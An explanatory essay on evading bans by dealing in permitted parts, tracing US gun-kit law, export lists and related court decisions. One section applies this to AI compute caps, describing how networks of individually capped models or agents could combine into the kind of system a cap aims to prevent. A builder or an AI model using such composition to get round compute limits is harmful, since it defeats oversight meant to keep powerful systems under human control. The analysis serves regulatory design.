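# Banned items rebuilt from permitted parts: lessons from firearms, chemical and export law for limits on AI agents

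## How a ban on an item can be avoided through its parts

Component-based evasion is the practice of avoiding a rule on an item by dealing in permitted parts, or in unfinished versions, from which someone then makes the item. For example, the American company Polymer80 sold a kit named "Buy Build Shoot" with all the components of a semi-automatic pistol. In a government test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes. US law requires firms that make or sell firearms to hold a licence, keep sales records, run background checks on buyers and mark their guns with serial numbers. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), some kit sellers maintained that none of these rules applied to them because what they shipped was not yet a firearm.

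Any rule has to describe what it covers, and whatever falls just outside the description stays lawful. In *Revising export control lists*, a study of the lists of goods that need an export licence, Evans (2014) distinguishes the object a company ships from the "item", which is only the description on the list. Somebody has to decide whether the two match, and a trader who wants to avoid a match can change the object until it no longer fits the description. Evans notes that if a list named particular companies' products, the companies could take them off the list just by renaming them.

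Ordinary language has no sharp line between an item and its parts either. People say they have bought a table when it is still in a flat box and needs hours of assembly, and the Supreme Court relied on this usage when it held that at least some gun kits are already weapons. But few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. The Court compared the problem to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed, and it left exactly where to draw the line to later cases.

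### Four ways around a rule

A seller can get around a rule by selling the item unfinished. With the pistol kit, the buyer does the last half hour of work, and the seller claims to have sold only parts.

Another way to avoid a ban is to divide the item's function between parts, so that no single part fits the legal description. US law treats one part of a gun, the frame or receiver, as the gun itself. For about fifty years, the regulations defined it as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. In an AR-15 rifle, two parts house these components between them, so some courts held that the lower part did not meet the definition. In *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022), ATF, the federal firearms agency, warned that if other courts followed them, as many as 90 percent of the firearms in the country might have no regulated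 part. Such gaps can arise unintentionally. The AR-15's split receiver came out of military manufacture and predates the regulation, so nobody designed it to escape the definition.

A trader can also substitute a similar item that is not banned. In the drug trade, for example, designer precursors are unlisted chemicals made so that a buyer can easily turn them back into a listed precursor, a chemical from which a drug is made. Evans describes a similar weakness in export controls on biology, where the list covers modified organisms that contain certain genetic sequences from listed microbes but does not cover a new organism without those sequences, even if it later proves harmful.

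Lastly, someone can get around a threshold by combining many items that each fall below it. Governments once restricted computer exports based on performance. Networks then allowed users to link ordinary computers in different countries into a supercomputer of any size.

A remedy for one of these methods may not work against another. A rule on unfinished goods would not have helped with the networked computers, because each computer was complete and the problem was how many there were.

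### Kinds of rule

Legislators have drawn the line in at least seven ways, often using several of them in the same statute.

The most familiar kind of rule is a list that names each controlled item. In drug law, adding a substance to such a list is called scheduling. Export lists can be very exact. One European entry covers cameras whose infrared sensors use a specified material and respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. A threshold rule covers anything above a set number, such as a speed or a quantity. Thresholds are easy to check, but they let anyone see exactly how far they can go without being covered.

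A key-part rule regulates one component as if it were the whole item. American gun law does this with the frame or receiver, and does not regulate barrels, triggers and magazines that shops sell separately. Such a rule works as long as the key part is hard to make at home. When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, most individuals could not afford the equipment to make a gun. The Supreme Court observed that 3D printing and better polymers have since changed that.

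A different test is ease of completion, meaning how much work remains. The 1968 Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the agency defines "readily" to mean by a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", taking into account the expertise, equipment, parts and expense required. Congress used a similar test in a combination-of-parts clause for "destructive devices", which include bombs and grenades. Under that clause, a set of parts counts as the device if a person could readily assemble the device from it.

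A functional definition classifies an item by what it does, regardless of its make or appearance. US law, for example, defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger".

Other rules depend on what the people handling an item intend or know. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical and precursor unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, so the same chemical can be legal in one factory and illegal in another. The idea goes back at least to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who divided goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace, now called dual-use items. He held that control of this last group should depend on the state of the war. Catch-all clauses go further and require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows,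 or the government has given notice, that the end use or end user is of concern.

These rules differ in what it takes to enforce them. A customs officer can check a wavelength or a serial number at the border. Someone has to run a test to find out whether a part can be finished quickly. A prosecutor has to prove a person's purpose and knowledge.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

A narrow rule is clear and easy to obey, which also makes it easy to avoid. Broadening the rule makes it harder to avoid, but it then applies to many people who have done nothing worrying.

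Evans explains that in export control, a more detailed list gives companies more room to argue that their products are not on it, and officials must revise it more often to keep up with technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, considers about 60 proposals in an average year, and a change takes at least a year to get from proposal to national practice, often much longer. A firm that can redesign a product within months will usually be ahead of the list. Because the lists are public, a sufficiently exact description of a dangerous object also starts to serve as a blueprint for it. A more general list reduces these problems, but more firms have to apply for licences and more officials have to interpret the wording.

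Evans concludes that a good definition must be general enough for all its users to understand and to last at least as long as it takes to amend. It must also be specific enough to exclude harmless objects, but not so specific that it becomes a set of instructions. These demands conflict, and no drafter, however skilled, can satisfy all of them for a technology that changes quickly.

From 1938, the US federal definition of a firearm included "any part or parts" of one, which would have left little room for argument about kits. In 1968 Congress narrowed the definition to cover only the frame or receiver. Mountain States Legal Foundation's *Amended Petition for Judicial Review* (2022), a court filing against the agency's rule on kits, quotes the explanation that it had proved "impractical to have controls over each small part of a firearm". The foundation had an interest in showing that Congress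 wanted a narrow law, but the change of wording is not in dispute, and the reason is believable because keeping records on every spring and screw would be hard. The narrower rule was easier to follow, but it left a gap that kit sellers used about half a century later.

A list can even become so broad that it no longer separates restricted goods from free ones. The Declaration of London of 1909 sorted seaborne goods into absolute contraband, conditional contraband and a free list, much as Grotius had. It also allowed each state to move goods to a stricter list on its own authority. During the First World War, Evans writes, essentially all trade became contraband.

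A test based on how easily a part can be completed is also vague, so an honest seller may not know whether a half-made part is regulated. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in the Supreme Court's decision on kits, wrote separately that the line is "not entirely clear" even though violations can lead to prison. He found some protection in what the government must prove about a defendant's knowledge. To convict someone over licences, records or serial numbers, it must prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, it generally has to prove only that the person knew the facts, and Kavanaugh saw a possible problem of fair notice there.

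Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry unfounded. She argued that firms in the gun trade already hold licences and know the statute, and that a firm in doubt can ask the agency to classify a product. Critics of the rule had complained that the agency's classification letters are neither public nor binding, so companies have no proper way to learn what the law is (ATF, 2022). The Justice Department answered that courts had rejected many such challenges to the word "readily", and it added an express exclusion for raw castings, forgings and similar blanks. Sotomayor's answer seems good for an established manufacturer with a product to submit. It helps a newcomer less, and it means that the agency decides what the rule covers case by case, through its letters.

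### AI models, agents and compute caps

The same problem arises for proposals to limit artificial intelligence by law, and a few terms are needed to see how.

Most current AI rests on neural networks. A neural network model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph of text. A model may have billions or trillions of weights, which developers set by training rather than by hand. In training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights a little so that the network scores better at some task, such as predicting the next piece of a text. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put the figure for the leading models of that time at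 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, that would take around a billion years. Running the finished model also takes computation, which is usefully measured as a rate, in FLOP per second.

A model on its own only produces output. Engineers extend it with a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools such as web search, a memory, and a loop that lets it act, look at the result and act again. A scaffold can also connect models to each other. In one arrangement Aguirre describes, one copy of a model proposes several solutions to a mathematical problem, another checks them, and a third writes up the answer. Models and programs that work together this way form a composite system. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Whether a system is an agent is a matter of degree, since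 it may need a person's approval at every step, at a few steps or at none.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power used to train or run an AI system. In the terms used above, it is a rule by threshold. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, to keep developers from building systems beyond human control. He is most concerned about AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. He would still allow "Tool AI", which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three or has firm guarantees of control. Compute is an attractive target for limits because it can be counted and because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. However, Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

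Relying on two proxies in a row allows the kinds of avoidance seen in the gun and computer cases. Aguirre himself recommends composite systems in which no component comes close to general human-level ability and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. He means systems under strict human control, and his method of counting compute would include more than one model's share, but the same engineering would work for a builder with bad intentions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a "patchwork" hypothesis that general ability could first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them general alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews research in which organised groups of agents did better than their members could separately. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that an operator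 can bring about coordination across a whole group by improving only the links between agents, a change that tests of each agent would not detect. The same analysis suggests a limit, since crude agents may be able to fill the roles of coder and reviewer without ever forming an organisation. If the law caps every model, whether someone can still build the kind of agent it meant to prevent from capped models depends on how much a group can make up for weak members, which is an empirical question.

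## Gun kits and unfinished receivers

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, soon after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King. Congress had found that criminals could too easily get untraceable guns, often by ordering them through the mail to avoid state laws on in-person sales. The Act imposed duties on the gun trade, all of which depend on its definition of a "firearm".

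Two of the definition's four branches matter for kits, and the other two cover silencers and destructive devices. The weapon branch covers any weapon that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The frame branch counts the frame or receiver of such a weapon as a firearm too, so a bare pistol frame needs the same serial number, sales record and background check as a complete pistol.

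Serial numbers make it possible to trace guns, as Parsons explains in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (2026), an article for the gun-control group Everytown. Dealers keep their own sales records and hand them to ATF only when they go out of business. Federal law forbids a register of gun owners, so ATF staff can search those files by serial number but not by name, and they cannot look up a gun that has no number.

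Congress did not define "frame" or "receiver". A 1968 small-arms dictionary described the frame as "the basic structure and principal component of a firearm", and it made sense to regulate a part that every gun seemed to have. But a buyer could then collect nearly all the other parts without any check, so the law's effect depended heavily on when a piece of metal or plastic became a frame.

### Stopping just short of a frame

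For years ATF decided that question by looking at the object alone. In a 2004 letter quoted in the Supreme Court dissent, the agency said it judged how complete a sample was and compared it with a finished firearm of the same type. A manufacturer could therefore stop work a little early and sell the result as a piece of metal. The trade called these "80%" receivers. In an earlier case about printed guns, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, said that such a product looked "quite a bit like a lower receiver" but was not legally one, so people could buy and sell it freely.

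The law also allowed customers to finish the part themselves. Only licensed businesses have to mark guns with serial numbers, so a person who makes a gun for personal use does not have to number it. Each allowance is reasonable alone, since a steel mill should not need a gun dealer's licence and Congress had shown little interest in policing hobbyists. Together, they let a company sell most of a gun and a customer make the rest without either recording anything.

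Some sellers then supplied the tools a beginner lacked along with the components, according to the Congressional Research Service. The legal status of these products was never as secure as sellers claimed. ATF had ruled that certain unfinished frames were not firearms, but since the early 1990s it had also ruled that others were, including some no more finished than the frames Polymer80 sold.

Many of the buyers were hobbyists who enjoyed assembling the guns, but police began to find them at crime scenes. Law-enforcement agencies sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace them were "almost entirely futile". ATF counted about 45,240 suspected home-made guns recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF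 cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Police choose which guns to submit for tracing, and they may have reported more of these guns as they learned to recognise them. Better reporting could explain some of the twelvefold rise in four years, but probably not all of it.

### One receiver in two parts

The AR-15's split receiver created a separate gap, unrelated to unfinished goods. ATF had long treated the rifle's lower part, which holds the hammer and trigger, as the receiver, even though the bolt sits in the upper part. In *United States v. Jimenez* and *United States v. Roh*, defendants argued that the lower part did not meet the old regulation's definition of a receiver, and the courts agreed because it housed only some of the required components. The upper part did not meet the definition either, so a complete, working rifle could have no receiver under the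 law.

ATF fixed this in 2022 by changing the description. A frame or receiver now has to house only some of the key components, and the regulation defines the term separately for handguns, other guns and silencers, with pictures. If a frame comes apart into modules, the manufacturer has to mark the outermost one. Most earlier classifications still stand, so owners and makers of existing designs had little to relearn. The plaintiffs who challenged the rest of the rule in the Supreme Court did not contest this change, and the Court did not review it.

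Designating one part of a gun in advance as the regulated part is a fairly easy remedy to apply. An inspector can find the outermost housing and check it for a serial number, without asking how long the part would take to finish or what the owner meant to do with it. This works less well for unfamiliar designs, which the agency still has to classify.

### The 2022 rule on unfinished goods

The more disputed half of the rule took effect in August 2022. It expanded the definition of a firearm to include a parts kit that someone can readily complete or assemble into a working gun, and the definition of a frame or receiver to include a partially complete one that someone can readily finish.

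ATF weighs eight factors to decide what "readily" means in a given case: the time the work takes, its difficulty, the expertise and equipment it requires, the availability of any missing parts, the expense, the scope of the work and its feasibility. The list is open-ended, and the rule assigns no fixed weights. Work can count as readily done even if a faster or easier method exists.

For the sake of foundries and plastics firms, the rule covers an object only once it has "reached a stage of manufacture" where it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. This excludes unformed blocks of metal, liquid polymer, and raw forgings, castings and printed blanks. ATF therefore has to decide both whether a half-made object is recognizable as a future gun part and whether a buyer could readily finish it.

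In making those decisions, the agency may now also consider the templates, jigs, tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller provides. A jig is a guide that holds a workpiece and shows where to cut. In an open letter to dealers, ATF showed photographs of two unfinished receivers, neither of which had any machining in the key areas. One came with a jig and drill bits, which made it a firearm under the rule. The other came without them and was not a firearm. Justice Clarence Thomas later objected that a thing that can never be part of a frame cannot turn a piece of metal into one. A jig doesn't change the metal, but it greatly reduces the work left for the buyer, which is what the factors measure.

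The rule also requires a licensed dealer who takes in a home-made gun to mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. Dealers must keep their records indefinitely, rather than for 20 years as before. ATF cancelled its earlier rulings that particular unfinished frames and kits were not firearms, so sellers could no longer rely on them. People making guns for themselves kept their exemption, although the rule covered the businesses that supplied them.

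### The argument in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Manufacturers, home gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the 1968 Act never covers a kit or an unfinished frame, however little work remains. Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal trial court in Fort Worth, agreed in 2023 and set the rule aside. The Fifth Circuit largely upheld his decision, reasoning that a part cannot be a receiver and not yet a receiver at the same time. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

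Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the weapon branch of the definition, which has two requirements. The item must be a weapon, and it must be able to fire, designed to fire, or readily convertible into one that fires.

For the first requirement, Gorsuch relied on how people use artifact nouns, the linguistic term for words that name manufactured things. These words usually refer to an object by its intended function, so people often use them for an unfinished object if its function is obvious. People still call a rifle a weapon when its owner has taken it apart for cleaning, and the plaintiffs accepted this. Polymer80's kit contained every necessary part, and its purpose was obvious.

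Another reason came from the Act's wording, which gives a starter gun as an example of a weapon. Starter guns fire blanks at sporting events, and manufacturers block their barrels, so they generally cannot fire a bullet and are not designed to. A starter gun can meet the definition only because it could readily be converted to fire one. Congress had therefore counted at least one object as a weapon before anyone had converted it into a working gun.

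The Court also used the starter gun to judge the second requirement. An appeals court had found in 2006 that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with everyday tools. The beginner who built the Polymer80 pistol in 21 minutes also used common tools, with instructions from public videos. Gorsuch reasoned that if the starter gun is readily convertible, the kit must be too. This comparison shows that the Act covers a product needing no more work than a starter gun, but leaves open how much more work would take a product outside the Act.

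The plaintiffs replied that Congress had expressly covered parts elsewhere, as in the 1938 statute and the combination-of-parts clauses for silencers and destructive devices. The weapon branch of the 1968 Act has no such words, so they inferred that it covers no collection of parts. Gorsuch thought this was perhaps their best argument, and he agreed that the weapon branch is narrower than those provisions. ATF itself conceded that it could not use the Act to regulate stand-alone triggers or barrels. But the plaintiffs had to show that the weapon branch covers no kits at all, and a narrower provision can still cover some.

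The frame provision was harder for the government because it lacks the words "readily be converted". Gorsuch pointed to an unfinished Polymer80 frame that, according to the record, a novice could complete within minutes, and argued that "frame" is an artifact noun like "weapon". The Act also requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" of every firearm, including silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense, so Congress was evidently not using the words strictly. ATF had also regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the Court that his clients had no "quarrel" with that earlier practice, and so more or less gave up arguing that only finished frames count.

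### The dissents and the open boundary

Thomas thought the majority had rewritten the statute. Congress included language about conversion or assembly in the provisions on weapons, silencers and destructive devices but left it out of the provision on frames, and courts normally presume that such an omission is deliberate. ATF had taken the same view in January 2021, when it told a court in New York that an unfinished frame is not a firearm merely because someone can readily convert it into one.

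Thomas argued that a gun kit is not a weapon, because a weapon is something to fight with and a box of unfinished parts is not. He saw the starter gun as a single odd item that Congress had added by name, which proved nothing about other objects. He also distinguished a disassembled rifle, which its owner only has to put together, from a kit, whose buyer has to finish a part first. He feared that if an object already is whatever someone might convert it into, the government could try to treat ordinary AR-15s as unfinished machine guns. The majority answered that a different statute, with different wording, governs machine guns, and that the government had disclaimed any such reading.

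His argument is stronger on frames than on kits. The text on frames lacks the crucial phrase, so the majority had to rely on ordinary usage and past practice. The statute does include the phrase for kits, and its definition covers a blocked starter gun, which makes it hard to argue that every weapon must already work.

The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole instead of its use against a particular product. The majority understood the parties to agree that such a challenge fails if the rule is lawful in at least some cases, so one kit and one frame that the rule could lawfully cover were enough to decide the appeal. Thomas replied with a hypothetical statute that defines a motorcycle as a two-wheeled motor vehicle with pedals. If an agency added that the term includes "any motorized vehicle", the addition would be plainly wrong but would survive this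 test, because some motorized vehicles are motorcycles.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented separately and on this issue alone. He agreed that the Act covers the two Polymer80 products, and he would have joined the majority if he had been satisfied that its test was right. But the parties had barely argued about the test, and he thought it unfair to hold the plaintiffs to a concession they had not made. He also stressed that the Court had not held that the Act covers any other kit or frame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disputed his suggestion that the Act covers only products as close to completion as possible. Neither she nor Gorsuch offered a different line, and Gorsuch left the harder products to later cases.

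### The rule since the decision

One of those later cases continued the same lawsuit. Defense Distributed, a Texas company known for its printable gun designs, returned to O'Connor's court with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, to argue constitutional claims that the Supreme Court had not considered. In a brief, Defense Distributed (2025) argued that the rule denied people fair notice of what was punishable and invited arbitrary enforcement. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reported that O'Connor ruled for the company and the foundation on two grounds on 17 August 2026.

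The first was vagueness. In *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, Josh C quotes O'Connor's finding that the eight factors, which have no threshold or weights, come down to "guesswork and intuition". O'Connor made the same complaint about the lower limit, because the rule does not define the point at which a block of metal being made into a gun becomes "clearly identifiable". The criticism is fair for products in the middle of the range but less persuasive for a complete kit like Polymer80's. ATF could remove much of the vagueness by setting a numerical threshold, such as one hour of work, but manufacturers could then design products that take slightly longer.

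O'Connor's other ground was the Second Amendment. Under current doctrine, the government must show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whereas this rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people barred from owning them. He described making one's own firearms as common in early America. This second ground applies only to weapons, but the vagueness objection could arise under any law that depends on how easily someone could finish an item.

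The ruling protects only Defense Distributed and the foundation's present and future members, and only for four of the company's products: a frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. The rule continued to apply to everyone else. O'Connor sided with the government on three claims under administrative law. Everytown's legal arm called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said it expected the Justice Department to appeal.

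The Trump administration has been friendlier to gun owners than its predecessor was, but it defended the rule in court and has not repealed it. In April 2026, AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had learned there would be no replacement. ATF has been less definite. On 29 April, ATF (2026) announced 34 final and proposed changes to its regulations. On its question-and-answer page, under the heading "Frame or Receiver", the agency explains that lawyers are still reviewing some "more technically challenging" rules.

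One of the proposals would undo a smaller part of the 2022 rule, the requirement that dealers keep records indefinitely. ATF is weighing a limit of 20 or 30 years, according to the legal summary *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. A serial number helps police only while someone still has the matching record, and Parsons estimates that the change could hinder roughly 50,000 traces of crime guns a year. That figure comes from an interested party, since Everytown campaigns against the proposal.

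A case that did not involve kits raised a more basic challenge to the system. A jury had convicted Jeremiah Deare of conspiring to deal in firearms without a licence and of making false statements in dealers' records, and he had received a 97-month prison sentence. The trial judge had held that licensing and record-keeping duties do not affect the right to keep or bear arms and that, even if they did, they fit the historical tradition. In *United States v. Deare* (2026), decided on 19 November, two of the three judges on a Fifth Circuit panel held that the Second Amendment's text does cover gun sales, a point the government had conceded at oral argument. They sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing law is valid. If courts eventually struck down the licensing and record-keeping duties, whether a kit counts as a firearm would matter much less, because the label would bring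 fewer obligations.

### Printed guns and the effect of the rule

The 2022 rule regulates sellers, so it can do little about guns printed at home. In 2013 Defense Distributed published a design for a gun made almost entirely of printed parts, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days. ATF says individuals may still make detectable firearms for their own use with a 3D printer or other tools, and generally do not need to put serial numbers on them unless they are in the business of making guns.

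Governments trying to control these guns have turned to the design files and the machines used to make them. In 2018, a settlement with the US Justice Department let Defense Distributed publish its files, but a federal judge declared the settlement illegal the next year. When the company and its allies challenged a New Jersey law on such files, a trial judge distinguished expressive code, which the First Amendment always protects, from purely functional code, which it might not protect. Courthouse News reported that the challengers had given too little information about their files for the court to determine which kind they were. In February 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. California legislators have taken up a bill that would require 3D printers to have software that blocks the printing of guns.

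The federal rule's effect is hard to measure. The national counts above end in 2021, the year before it took effect, so they show why ATF acted but not what happened next. Simply comparing later years with 2021 would not settle the matter either. O'Connor set the rule aside in 2023, and for most of its first three years sellers could not know whether it would survive. States also differ in their attitude to kits, and 22 of them asked the Supreme Court to uphold the rule while 27 asked it not to. Recoveries might fall because of a state law or a general fall in gun crime, or rise because printers became cheaper.

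A better test would compare states that already had strict laws on kits with states that had none, and would count printed guns separately from guns built from kits. ATF's category of "privately made firearm" combines them, since it covers any gun made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer and without a licensed manufacturer's serial number. Under this definition, a gun built from a kit sold lawfully since 2022 may also drop out of the ghost-gun statistics, even if it is used in a crime, because its frame is numbered. Police could trace that gun to a buyer, which was one of the rule's aims, but a lower count of ghost guns would not by itself mean that people were building fewer guns from kits or using fewer of them in crimes.

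## Owning all the parts of a banned weapon

The buyer of an unfinished frame still has to finish it. A person can also own every finished part of a weapon and keep the parts in separate drawers. Assembly would take only a few minutes, but a law that bans just the weapon might not apply until someone puts it together.

In the United States, this problem arises mainly under the National Firearms Act of 1934. The Act covers a short list of weapons, including machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and destructive devices. Each weapon must be federally registered, and possessing an unregistered one is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

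### Three clauses on parts

For three of these weapons, Congress wrote a combination-of-parts clause, which treats a set of unassembled parts as the weapon itself. The definitions are in the *Internal Revenue Code*, which takes its silencer definition from a separate criminal statute. The three clauses differ in what a prosecutor has to prove.

| Weapon | Parts that count as the weapon | Design or purpose | Ease of assembly |
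|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | A combination from which one "can be assembled", in a person's possession or control | Nothing to prove | Nothing to prove |
| Destructive device | A combination for converting something into one | Designed or intended for that use | "Readily assembled" |
| Silencer | A combination for assembling or making one | Designed and intended for that use | Nothing to prove |
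| Silencer, single part | Any one part | Intended only for that use | Nothing to prove |
| Short-barrelled rifle | No clause on parts | | |

The machine gun clause is the strictest. Under it, someone who owns a full set of parts counts as having a machine gun, even if they don't plan to build one.

"Designed" and "intended" require different evidence. A prosecutor can usually prove design from the object, by showing what its features are good for. Evidence of a person's intention is more likely to come from messages, purchases and conversations. The clause on destructive devices requires only one of the two. Read literally, it covers purpose-built parts whose owner has no plans for them, and also ordinary parts that someone means to turn into a bomb. For a set of silencer parts, the prosecutor must prove both design and intention.

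The word "only" means the prosecutor has to show that nobody meant the part for anything else, so a part with a real second use falls outside the clause. "Solely and exclusively" has the same effect in the rule on single parts that convert a gun into a machine gun. Such wording requires a lot of proof, but it allows the law to regulate one part without also regulating every tube and spring.

The words "possession or under the control" in the machine gun clause can cover parts kept in different places. Courts say that a person has constructive possession of something kept elsewhere if they have the power and the intention to control it, so parts in a rented storage unit can belong to the same set as parts at home. Justice David Souter wrote in 1992 that machine gun parts "need not even be in any particular proximity to each other". Halbrook, who argued *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms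 Co* for the manufacturer, doubts this in his analysis of the same title. He points out that the statute refers to a "combination" of parts, which suggests that they have to be together.

### A pistol sold with a rifle kit

The case concerned short-barrelled rifles, for which Congress had written no parts clause. Thompson/Center Arms made a single-shot pistol called the Contender, with a ten-inch barrel, and packaged it with a kit containing a shoulder stock, a 21-inch barrel and a wooden fore-end. A buyer could use the whole kit to make an ordinary long rifle, which the Act does not cover, but attaching the stock and keeping the pistol's barrel made a rifle with a barrel well under the legal minimum of 16 inches. The trial court found that attaching the stock took less than five minutes. The company paid the federal tax on making a short-barrelled rifle and sued to get it back.

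At the Supreme Court oral argument in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Company* (1992), the government's lawyer, James Feldman, compared the package to a new bicycle whose buyer still has to attach the handlebars. He warned that if the company won, a gang could fill a warehouse with weapons that each lacked a piece or two, then attach the missing pieces when needed. A justice replied that criminals could do much the same under the government's reading by buying the barrels, stocks and receivers separately.

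The justices also asked about someone who buys a complete pistol and a complete rifle with interchangeable parts. Feldman said ATF allowed this if both guns were fully assembled. He thought a shop would break the law by selling one customer the same two guns in pieces, at least if everyone knew that the parts could quickly make a short rifle. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that, on this view, an owner who took both guns apart to clean them would possess an illegal weapon. Halbrook told the Court that the agency had never taken this position before Feldman did so that day.

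The Court ruled for the company by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about the reason. Souter wrote for a plurality of three, with Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. The Act defines "make" to include "putting together" a weapon and "otherwise producing" one. From this he concluded that a person can make a short-barrelled rifle without assembling it, by bringing together parts that could make nothing else, or a lawful gun and a part whose only use is to convert it. His example was a pistol and an attachable shoulder stock in different drawers of the same dresser.

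The Contender package was different because its parts also made a lawful rifle. Souter therefore rejected the bicycle comparison. A box of bicycle parts makes only a bicycle, but these parts could be assembled in three ways, and the company intended only two of them. He could not tell from the statute's text or history whether Congress meant to cover such a set.

He resolved the doubt by applying the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. This was a tax case, but the same definition applies in criminal prosecutions, and Feldman had conceded at the argument that it must mean the same thing in both settings. The Act also does not require a prosecutor to show that a defendant knowingly broke the law, so a broad reading of an unclear definition would have put owners at greater risk.

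Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, also relied on lenity but found a different ambiguity. He thought it unclear whether loose parts could be a rifle at all, since Congress had mentioned parts in its definitions of other weapons but not in this one. In his view, Souter had invented the test of whether the parts had some other useful purpose. Scalia added that the Act defines a rifle as a weapon "intended to be fired from the shoulder", and that the company intended the gun to be fired that way only with the long barrel. The company had carved a warning into the stock against using it with a barrel under 16 inches.

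Scalia's reading is closer to the text, but it would leave a large gap. A justice had asked Halbrook about a kit with only a receiver, a short barrel and a shoulder stock, which can only be assembled into an illegal rifle. Halbrook first said the Act would cover at least some such kits, but when pressed, he agreed that under his own argument it would not.

Justice Byron White wrote for the four dissenters, who would have treated any parts that someone can readily assemble into a short-barrelled rifle as that rifle, whatever else the parts can make. That rule would have been simpler to apply, but it would have affected many people with no interest in short rifles. Halbrook estimates that tens of thousands of Contender owners had already bought rifle kits from other manufacturers. Justice John Paul Stevens, one of the four, added that he would have sided with the company in a criminal case.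 He saw no need for lenity in a tax dispute, given the importance of controlling concealable guns. Halbrook objects that Stevens never explained how the same words could have different meanings in tax and criminal cases.

Only three justices adopted Souter's useful-purpose test, but the dissenters' broader test would cover everything that his did. Seven of the nine therefore agreed that a set of parts with no use except to make a short-barrelled rifle already counts as one. Lenity helped the company only because its package fell outside that category, where the statute was unclear. In its 2025 decision on pistol kits, the Supreme Court did not apply lenity because it found the text clear enough.

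### What the decision left covered

ATF (2011) turned Souter's opinion into guidance in its Ruling 2011-4. Under the ruling, unassembled parts in close proximity count as a short-barrelled rifle if they have no useful purpose except to make one, or if they convert a complete weapon into one. A pistol kept with an attachable stock therefore counts, as does a long rifle kept with an attachable short barrel. An owner of a kit like the Contender's may build the pistol, change it into a long rifle and change it back, but assembling the short rifle still requires registration.

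As a result, adding a part can make a set lawful. A pistol and a stock together are an unregistered weapon, but adding a long barrel to the box makes them a permitted kit. During the 1992 argument, a justice asked why a set of parts would stop being a rifle because the seller put a fourth item in the package. Souter answered that the extra item gives the other parts a lawful use. This protects honest customers, but it also lets a buyer who wants the short rifle own every part needed for it. That buyer breaks the law only by assembling the rifle, which the police are unlikely to see.

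The ruling also makes a gun's legal status depend on its history. A gun first built as a pistol, converted to a rifle and then converted back is still a pistol. A gun first built as a rifle and later shortened to the same size is a "weapon made from a rifle" and needs registration. An inspector could not always tell the two apart by looking.

### Silencer parts sold as cleaning products

More recent cases have concerned "solvent traps", which catch the fluid used to clean a gun barrel. An ordinary one is a piece of clear plastic that costs $10 to $20. Some companies used the same name for metal devices that closely resembled silencers but needed a further step to work as silencers.

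ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Firearms Licensees* (2023) warned dealers that many of these devices were already silencers in law. ATF classifies a device by its objective design features, regardless of its label. The agency also rejected the defence that the product was incomplete, because the Act covers even a single part intended only for making a silencer. The law requires the manufacturer to register a silencer, so customers who had already bought one of these devices could not make it legal by registering it themselves. ATF could only suggest that they contact the agency about how to give it up.

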